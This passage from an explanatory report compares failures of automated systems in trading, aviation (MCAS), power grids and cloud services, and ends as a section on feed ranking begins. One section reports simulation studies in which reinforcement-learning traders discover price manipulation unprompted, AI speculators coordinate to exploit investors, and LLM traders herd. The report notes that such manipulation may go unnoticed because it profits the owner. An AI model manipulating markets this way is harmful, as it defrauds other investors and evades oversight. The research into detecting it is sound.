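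Knight's trading also gave some other investors worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% during those 45 minutes and Knight made more than half of all trades by volume. The SEC describes no price effects after that period, and Knight seems to have suffered most of the lasting damage. Its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

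### The crash of 6 May 2010

Unlike Knight's router, which was broken, the selling algorithm at the centre of the "Flash Crash" two years earlier followed its user's instructions.

The main official account is a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length. On an afternoon when markets were already volatile, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm that targeted a selling rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

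High volume usually suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that traders are reselling the same contracts to one another. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little for long, were among the first buyers. Their trading that day appears to have created what *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) calls "hot potato" volume. The algorithm responded to the rise in volume by sending more sell orders, according to CNNMoney's summary of the report, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

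The strength of such feedback depends on how often contracts are resold. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *n* times within a minute, counting the first sale. Each sale then adds *n* contracts to the volume, and the 9% rule adds 0.09*n* sales in the next minute. If *n* is 5, each sale leads to 0.45 further sales, and selling settles at about 1.8 times the rate it would have without feedback. If *n* is 12, each sale leads to 1.08 further sales, and selling accelerates until the order runs out or something stops it. These values of *n* are invented, but the rule does not check whether the volume comes from real demand.

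Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini fell by 5.1%. The number of contracts buyers were waiting to buy dropped to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Like the algorithm, the safeguard followed a fixed rule, and it acted without anyone's approval. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose by 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

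Despite the pause, more than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Many of these trades were for ordinary investors. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:08 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

#### How much did the selling program cause?

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good evidence, since their data identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These traders never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than about 1,500, so the two groups could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

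In the 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last available orders at each price ahead of slower traders. They are more cautious in the later *Journal of Finance* version, where they report that the relationship between price changes and these traders' holdings was the same during the crash as on the previous days, but do not infer causes from it. Even so, shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell further. Ordinary behaviour by high-frequency traders may therefore be enough to worsen a crash.

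The exchange, CME, had a different view. Two weeks after the crash, the head of its parent company testified to the Senate that its markets had functioned properly (Duffy, 2010). The 35,000 contracts that the program sold were about 2% of the roughly 1.6 million that CME counted as traded in the hour around the crash. This percentage probably understates the program's importance. Fast traders can produce enormous volume by passing contracts back and forth, but somebody has to hold the contracts at the end, and the program was selling far more than the usual intermediaries would hold.

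Researchers also disagree about the program's orders. The data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders designed to trade immediately against waiting buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found in 2016 that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade that way. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found signs that trading had become unusually one-sided hours before the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, alleging that his automated fake sell orders had added to the selling pressure that day.

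The official report relied partly on an early version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, all four of whom had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, so the two do not independently confirm each other. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner at the time, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". That seems right, because although the program was probably an important trigger, it did so much damage because buyers were already scarce and other traders' algorithms reacted to the same falling prices.

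### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup's London trading business, a person made the first mistake. A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. Each unit of the index was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the order through the bank's systems:

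| Stage | Value (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks, which a trader cannot override | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended by further controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Left available for sale | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

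The trader checked the order, but an outside data feed was down, and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1. The field that should have shown the order's value therefore read −58,000,000, which looked right to someone who meant to sell $58 million of shares. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

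The algorithm then began to sell $189 billion of shares. It was designed to spread the sales over the day in line with trading volume and was not required to check whether the total made sense. The slow pace limited the damage. The trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after entering it, by which time the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the total, but still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

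Monitoring by other staff achieved little. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. While Citigroup's own order was trading, the desk phoned colleagues and checked newswires to find out why the market had fallen. Another team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

Automatic controls, by contrast, held back about $418 billion, or 94% of the mistaken order. They would have stopped all of it if Citigroup's London desk had limited the total value of a basket, as the New York desk had done since 2013. Another control suspends trading in a share after a large price move. Citigroup had raised the threshold for this control from 5% to 15% at the start of the COVID pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

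The main index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, but the drop lasted only a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.4 million for each minute the order was live, a third of Knight's average loss per minute. The FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's regulator of large financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million, partly because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls (*Final Notice*, 2024). Citigroup received a 30% discount on each fine for settling.

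The case is a problem for the view that human approval is the main safeguard. A person was involved at every step before the algorithm started, and approved an order thousands of times too large. However, a person also eventually cancelled the order, after the automatic controls had let $24.6 billion through.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Knight and Citigroup each had a fault in their own systems, but a fixed rule on a cryptocurrency exchange can force thousands of unrelated traders to sell at once even when no system is faulty.

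Perpetual futures are contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on a coin's price with a small deposit. Someone who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position loses it all if the price falls by 10%. The exchange's software normally sells the position before that happens, which is known as liquidation. These forced sales push the price down and can trigger more liquidations. If the money behind losing positions runs out, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging as a last resort. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that a public rule then makes the winning traders bear some of the losses. The exchange closes some of their profitable positions early, whether they agree or not.

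On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with new tariffs of 100%. Crypto exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, by the data firm Amberdata, puts the total at $9.89 billion over 14 hours, with 70% of it in 40 minutes. Both figures measure the size of the positions, which is much larger than what traders lost. If traders had deposited a tenth of each position, $19 billion of liquidations would wipe out about $1.9 billion of their money.

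*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) gives the most detailed analysis, using records from Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced trade. It estimates the branching ratio, the number of dollars of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling sets off. This ratio is how far a dollar of selling moves the price, multiplied by how many dollars of positions the exchange must liquidate for a given price move. A ratio of 1 or more would mean a runaway cascade, as in the arithmetic for the 2010 selling program. Below 1, total selling is the initial selling divided by (1 − ratio).

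Garcia Seuma's main estimates were only about 0.1 to 0.2. At those values, $100 of initial forced selling grows to between $111 and $125. Feedback made the crash somewhat worse but does not explain its size. The initial shock was large, many positions were close to their liquidation prices, and buyers withdrew. Their withdrawal raised the quoted price impact of a trade on Hyperliquid to between 3 and 9 times its usual level across five crashes, including this one.

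Another fixed rule seems to have kept the feedback weak. In the October crash, Hyperliquid's backstop handled 63% of the forced selling outside the open market, so it could not push prices down directly. To protect itself, the exchange also closed some winning traders' positions through auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of positions closed this way that day.

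These measurements cover a single exchange, so they could miss feedback between exchanges. Binance, one of the biggest exchanges, no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations (*Where does the criticality live?*, 2026), so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis there.

Crypto prices did not bounce back as share prices had in 2010. FTI Consulting describes a broader sell-off that was still going on in December. But the tariff threat was real news that gave investors reason to sell regardless of the liquidation rules, so the long decline is weak evidence that the rules did lasting damage.

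### Traders that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward, such as trading profit. A trading system trained this way has a narrow goal, but its designers do not specify how it should reach that goal, so it has more discretion than Knight's router.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) tests whether a reinforcement learning trader can discover manipulation by itself. In some model markets, a trader's effect on the price is not proportional to the size of the trade. A trader can then sometimes profit from buying and later selling the same quantity, purely because of how its own orders move the price. The learning trader discovered such strategies without being asked to manipulate prices and without knowing the equations behind the market. It needed relatively little training data, as long as prices were not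 too volatile.

Several learning traders together might do more harm. Research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), suggests that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a related result, that learning agents amplify such trend-following. It also finds that market makers stop quoting prices once conditions worsen past a threshold, and return only after conditions have improved well beyond it.

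Traders built on language models can also produce bubbles by following price trends. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), they forecast that recent trends would continue, as many people do, but traded on their forecasts more consistently than human small investors. If many firms used the same model, they could share its errors, much like firms using the shared algorithms discussed earlier.

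A faulty router like Knight's loses its owner's money, so the owner has every reason to switch it off. A trading system that has learned to manipulate prices makes money for its owner and doesn't look broken, so it could run for months instead of minutes before someone stops it. A limit on order size would reduce the harm but would not detect manipulation that stays within the limit.

Regulators could look for evidence in market data. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* argues that regulators need to test how price changes relate to one another over time, because a test that ignores their order can miss the problem. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) trained three types of trader and looked for matching patterns in cryptocurrency data. It associates manipulation with rare but persistent stress, and herding with frequent but shallow stress. Such patterns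 cannot prove that an AI system was responsible, since people also manipulate crypto markets and copy one another's trades.

This research gives the best reason in finance to think that discretion adds a danger of its own. But most of the evidence comes from models and simulations, while Knight and Citigroup lost real money. It is still uncertain how well the results carry over to markets with human traders, competing firms and regulators.

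### Missing failures and quick recoveries

An investigation begins after somebody notices a failure. Knight's router handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, but the SEC did not report how many days the router had worked properly or how often other firms' routers had failed. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the case or compare it with the rate for AI agents.

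Smaller failures may become public only because a larger one follows. The SEC's order on Knight also describes a loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live prices. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority similarly describes a $2.7 million loss at Citigroup in 2018, after only part of a matched pair of orders reached an exchange. Brief crashes in single stocks often received no official explanation. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* attributes them to market regulation, which suggests a crash in an automated market need not be the algorithms' fault.

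Regulators look for broken rules, so their reports emphasise missing controls. A missed server also looks much more obvious afterwards than it did at the time. Outside researchers can't always check the regulators' conclusions. The CFTC, for example, cut off academic access to the relevant trading data after Kirilenko and colleagues published their first results.

The selection probably makes simple systems look worse relative to learning ones. A router that buys billions of dollars of unwanted shares is easy to notice, but a trader that manipulates prices successfully might never prompt an investigation.

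The markets' quick recovery also limits what these cases can show about the worst possible outcome. The 2010 crash was largely over in 36 minutes, and the fall during Citigroup's error lasted only a few minutes. Fixed rules can evidently ruin a large firm or drive away most of a market's buyers in less than an hour, but none of these investigations found that they had caused lasting damage to the financial system. That is partly because other buyers were available and, in 2010, because an exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Crypto markets had no comparable automatic halts in October 2025.

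## Investigations of failures in aircraft, power grids and cloud services

Exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades of May 2010, but an aircraft's control system can do permanent harm, and in less time than Knight's staff spent looking for the fault in their system. The official reports on such failures are also harder to interpret than the trading cases, because the automatic system was usually only one of several things that went wrong.

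### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in their redesigned housings they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing dealt with this partly through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing added MCAS partly to meet a rule about how the controls must feel as an aircraft approaches a stall, when the wings lose lift. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

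MCAS followed a fixed rule and had almost no discretion. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the reading passed a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still too high five seconds after they had done so, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, so it could not detect a difference between their readings.

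Boeing first limited each MCAS command to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, it raised the limit at low speeds to 2.5 degrees because the MAX handled badly near a stall. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two full commands without correction were enough to reach the end of its travel. At MCAS's normal rate of about 0.27 degrees a second, a full command took about nine seconds.

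#### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Bali replaced a sensor on one of Lion Air's aircraft. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times in the 3 minutes and 40 seconds the crew took to work out what to do. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped by telling them that the aircraft was diving. The captain switched off the electric trim and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. But the captain's logbook entry mentioned neither the stabilizer nor the switches, and the engineer in Jakarta cleared the aircraft to fly after working on other symptoms.

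The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept cancelling its commands with the trim switches, then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The force needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow. All 189 people on board died.

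Less than five months later, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly began reading 59 degrees higher than the right one. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what followed. The crew discussed the switches that disconnect the electric trim and apparently used them. By then the stabilizer had already moved so far that they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About half a minute before the crash they seem to have reconnected the trim, and five seconds after their last trim command MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

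In each case, two pilots were on the loop and could reach a switch that would disable MCAS. They had minutes to use it, but they had to diagnose the problem while holding the nose up.

#### The hazard class

American certification sorts possible failures into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure has to be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse it. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload. KNKT explains that a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million, a limit that generally requires two sensors. Only hazardous and catastrophic failures require the manufacturer to work through every way a part could fail and every combination of faults that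 could produce the failure. Boeing therefore did not have to analyse the effects of a single broken sensor in this way.

The class depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily notice the stabilizer moving, pull back on the column, trim away the extra force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. KNKT puts the assumed response time at three seconds, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) puts it at four. The difference may come from federal guidance on automatic flight systems, which allows at least one second for noticing a fault and three more for reacting to it. An international panel of aviation authorities, quoted in the House report, found no studies that supported the guidance.

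KNKT points out that the probability analysis leaves out human error, even though it often relies on the crew to contain a failure. If a fault occurred once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that the "major" class allows, and crews failed to recover from it one time in ten, it would destroy an aircraft every million flight hours.

Boeing tested the assumption, but under easier conditions than the real ones. Its engineers moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about speed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations, but decided they were no worse than a single one because the pilots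 would cancel each command in turn. The official reports seem to conflict on whether an unintended command of the full 2.5 degrees was tested. KNKT found that nobody had simulated one, whereas the NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and left its classification unchanged.

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabilizer and judged the result "catastrophic". Six internal Boeing documents issued between 2015 and 2018 mentioned the danger of such a slow response, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design did not change.

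The hazard class depends on how bad a failure could be, not on how far the system chooses its own actions. With the MAX, this consequence-based rule missed a dangerous system, so the case is poor evidence that autonomy-based rules miss such systems. The rule failed because it was applied on the assumption that a human reviewer would always perform correctly.

The simplicity of MCAS did help it escape attention in other ways. Boeing presented it to the FAA as a modification of an existing trim function that would activate only in limited conditions, and the FAA did not give it special attention. On the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to KNKT, Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background and that crews would not normally encounter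 it.

A higher hazard class might have prevented the crashes, because the analysis it required would probably have ruled out the single sensor by showing that one broken part could push the nose down again and again. Failure statistics alone might not have ruled it out. KNKT estimates that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the first crash. With two sensors on each aircraft, that is one failure in a million sensor hours, which is acceptable for a major hazard but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. However, a single failure is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Boeing's records for the whole 737 fleet show 25 stall warnings, mostly caused by these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. This is about one in 10 million, roughly at the limit for the hazardous class.

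Fixing MCAS did not require a more intelligent system. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed among the safety issues the system's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it moved the stabilizer. Boeing had already avoided all three in the version of MCAS it built for an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power to lower the nose, and a pilot could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

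### The North American blackout of 2003

Most accounts of the 2003 blackout feature a program that only reported what was happening on the grid and, unlike MCAS, controlled nothing. FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, used it to record events and sound an alarm in the control room when something went wrong. At about 14:14 on 14 August it stopped working without warning, and the operators kept relying on it although it could no longer alert them to new problems.

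This did no visible harm for most of the next hour. At 15:05:41, according to the chronology in BTW Media, FirstEnergy lost the first of several high-voltage lines when the line touched a tree. The remaining lines had to carry more power, voltages fell and more lines failed. A little after 16:00, the failures spread across the region too quickly for anyone to contain them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, with a combined demand of 61,800 megawatts. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

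The alarm program had no discretion and, like the missile-warning display, would score zero for efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix. Its effect was indirect and came from missing alarms rather than a false message.

FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour to act. Investigators concluded that the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported. This would have meant deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the power on for everyone else. Few operators would do that without good evidence that the grid was in danger, and the alarms were supposed to provide some of that evidence.

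How much of the blackout was the program's fault? The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) identifies four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system.
- Its staff did not know what state the grid was in that afternoon.
- It had not trimmed its trees adequately.
- The regional organisations that oversaw reliability gave it too little diagnostic support.

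The alarm failure belongs in the second group. It did not contribute to the tree contacts, and the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before the first contact, so the failure alone would not have caused a blackout. If the trees had been properly trimmed, it might have remained a problem only for FirstEnergy's computer department.

A working alarm might have given the operators up to an hour's warning, but it is less clear whether they would have used it well. The task force's interim account, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, describes an operator who was already concerned about low voltage at 13:13, an hour before the alarm program failed, and asked for more voltage support. Dispatchers considered the low voltages consistent with past experience. The alarm failure therefore seems to have removed a good chance of stopping the blackout.

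*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations rather than to "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line. This is a sensible way to decide who must fix the problem. It has a drawback as a general method for finding causes, because it would rule out software as a cause of any accident, including the two MAX crashes.

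### Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike

People were supervising the grid in Ohio, but they were badly informed. In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025, two automatic processes caused the damage before anyone could have noticed a problem.

AWS rents computing services to other organisations. Many of these services depend on one of its databases, DynamoDB. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the domain name system, which returns the numerical addresses of the machines to contact. AWS constantly changes these addresses as it adds or loses machines. It uses software to do this because it maintains hundreds of thousands of address records in each region.

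AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two components. A Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of an Enactor, in separate locations, each pick up the latest plan and put it into effect. On the night of 19 October two Enactors collided:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
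2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied the latest one.
3. The first Enactor finally reached the database's record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, found that the plan now in force was many generations old, and deleted it.

The deletion removed every address from the record and left the system unable to apply a new plan through any Enactor, so people had to repair it by hand. Both Enactors had acted as programmed, and neither had any discretion. The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which processes happen to finish.

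AWS ran three Enactors so that the others could carry on if one failed. With only one, this collision could not have happened. MCAS failed because it lacked a second sensor to check the first, while AWS had duplicated a component without making sure that the copies could not undo each other's work.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address record becomes empty |
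| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the record as the source of the outage |
| 2:25 a.m. | They restore the addresses |
| 4:14 a.m. | They begin restarting the overloaded system that manages physical servers |
| 9:36 a.m. | They switch off the automatic removal of "unhealthy" equipment |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual servers normally again |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS's main disruption ends |

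The original fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the disruption. Most of the rest came from other automatic systems that could not handle the recovery. The service that rents out virtual servers tracks its physical machines through leases, which it renews by checking each machine every few minutes. These checks needed the database, so leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, there were so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers resolved it by limiting new work and restarting the machines that handled the leases.

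Later that morning, a system that checks the health of network equipment began testing new servers before their connections were ready. It wrongly classified working equipment as broken and took it out of service, then put it back when the next test succeeded. Engineers improved the situation by turning off the automatic removal, which was a safety feature.

AWS does not report how many customers the outage affected or what it cost them. InfoQ (2025) says the outage hit most services in AWS's most popular region. But virtual servers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity one piece of network equipment can remove at once, which resembles the order limits that could have contained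 the trading failures.

The AWS outage spread because so many services depended on one record. An update from the security company CrowdStrike made systems fail together more directly, by putting the same fault on millions of separate computers. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file for its protective software, and Windows machines that loaded the file crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. The crashes led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and disrupted hospitals and banks.

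CrowdStrike's software had no meaningful autonomy in handling the file. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start and download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited for the result, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

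The blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power, is a harder test of the thesis that weakly autonomous systems can be the greater danger. A large number of power plants disconnected themselves from the grid, and no single controller failed as MCAS did.

Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, together about half the demand lost in 2003. The cascade took about 90 seconds. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

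The latest official account is the final report of an expert panel convened by the European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026). Experts from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout chaired the 49-member panel. The report attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage control, differences in how voltage was regulated, rapid reductions in plants' output and the disconnection of generators in Spain.

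Two kinds of fixed setting help explain how these factors made one another worse. Power plants have protective devices that disconnect them if the voltage rises above a set limit, since excess voltage can destroy equipment. Many plants also help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When such a plant disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises at neighbouring plants and another may reach its limit. Forced selling on a crypto exchange creates similar feedback. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says that no earlier blackout on the continental European grid had combined generator disconnections and rising voltages in this way.

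The other setting was the fixed power factor at which most wind and solar plants in Spain operated. The reactive power they absorbed therefore followed their output and did not respond to the voltage. When a plant quickly cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, just when the grid might have needed it to absorb more.

None of these devices had any discretion, and nobody could have intervened once the cascade began. Control-room staff did have time to act in the preceding half hour, when oscillations appeared. The steps they took calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage. As with the repair at Knight, staff responded reasonably to the problem they could see but worsened another that was harder to notice.

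The settings clearly helped to spread the failure, but they do not explain why voltage control had gaps or why grid operators regulated voltage in different ways. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* also lists poor visibility of small generators, an information problem, among the root causes. The panel did not blame a type of power plant. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026).

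There was also good reason for the protective devices to act, since restoring power could have taken far longer than 16 hours if plants had stayed connected until their equipment burned out. Part of the remedy is more automatic control with better fixed rules, for example having plants continuously adjust their reactive power to the voltage around them.

The blackout therefore supports only a limited version of the thesis, that simple devices with narrow jobs can together bring down the electricity supply of two countries faster than a person can react. It does not settle whether those devices were the cause or one of several.

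### Why "the controller did it" is rarely a safe verdict

The Indonesian report on Lion Air 610 lists nine contributing factors. As quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), it defines a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. By that definition, the single sensor, the faulty calibration and the incomplete logbook entry can all be contributing factors, and their shares need not add up to 100%.

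Suppose a disaster happens only if four independent safeguards all fail, and each has a 1-in-10 chance of failing when needed. The chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. Making any one safeguard perfectly reliable would prevent every disaster, so each could be blamed for all of them. It makes more sense to ask how much a particular system changes the odds. If any one safeguard always failed, the risk would be ten times as high.

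There is some evidence on that question for MCAS. Boeing's records include 27 occasions between 2001 and 2018 on which the stall warning of a 737 went off during or shortly after takeoff. The crew returned to the airport on 18 of these flights, diverted on three and continued to their destination on five, and the outcome of the last is unknown. Most of these aircraft cannot have had MCAS, because the MAX only entered service in 2017. Two of the three MAX flights that investigators examined ended in a crash. Three flights are a tiny sample, and investigators looked at them because of the crashes. Even so, the comparison strongly suggests that MCAS turned a fault that crews could usually manage into a potentially fatal one.

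Investigators who accept the same facts may still name different causes. The final Ethiopian report gave repeated commands from MCAS as the most probable cause of the second crash, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB responded that the report had left out evidence that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off part of the sensor. It also called a finding about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information on MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, placed much of the responsibility on Boeing's management and weak FAA oversight. These accounts differ more over how far back to trace the causes than over what MCAS did.

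Some of the investigators also had a stake in the findings. The NTSB represents the country where the aircraft was designed, Ethiopia investigated a crash involving its national airline, and AWS wrote the only detailed account of its own outage.

The other failures have no comparison as good as the one for MCAS. Nobody has counted how many blackouts FirstEnergy's alarms prevented before they failed, or how many outages AWS's Enactors avoided by redirecting traffic away from broken machines. Accident reports cannot show whether these jobs would be safer with less automation or with systems that had more discretion, and AWS could hardly manage its hundreds of thousands of address records by hand. An AI agent in place of the second Enactor might have detected that it was about to delete the only addresses for a major database, but it might also have made some other change that no engineer had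 thought to test.

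## Field experiments on recommender systems

Investigators could identify when MCAS and the AWS Enactors caused harm. A recommender system, which picks what each user of a social network or video site sees next, may influence people for years while working as its designers intended. Researchers therefore usually run experiments that compare people who see one ranking with similar people who see another.

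### How a feed is ranked

A ranker first collects candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and popular posts from accounts the user doesn't. A statistical model then predicts how likely the user is to have each type of reaction to each post. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by total score. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 the ranker at Twitter, now X, used predictions of ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

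Suppose a ranker uses three predictions. A like has a weight of 1, a reshare has a weight of 3, and engineers are considering whether to raise the weight of a comment from 2 to 10. The numbers are invented:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score (comment weight 2) | Score (comment weight 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
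| News report | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Angry political post | 8% | 10% | 1% | 0.31 | 1.11 |

With the lower weight, the photo comes first and the political post last. The higher weight reverses the order, although the posts and predictions are the same. The engineers may only have wanted to encourage conversation.

The ranker only orders posts, and people at the company choose its objective and weights. The order matters a great deal because few people scroll far enough to see a post with a low score. All of the ranker's effects come through the people who read the feed.

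### A small effect on 60 million people

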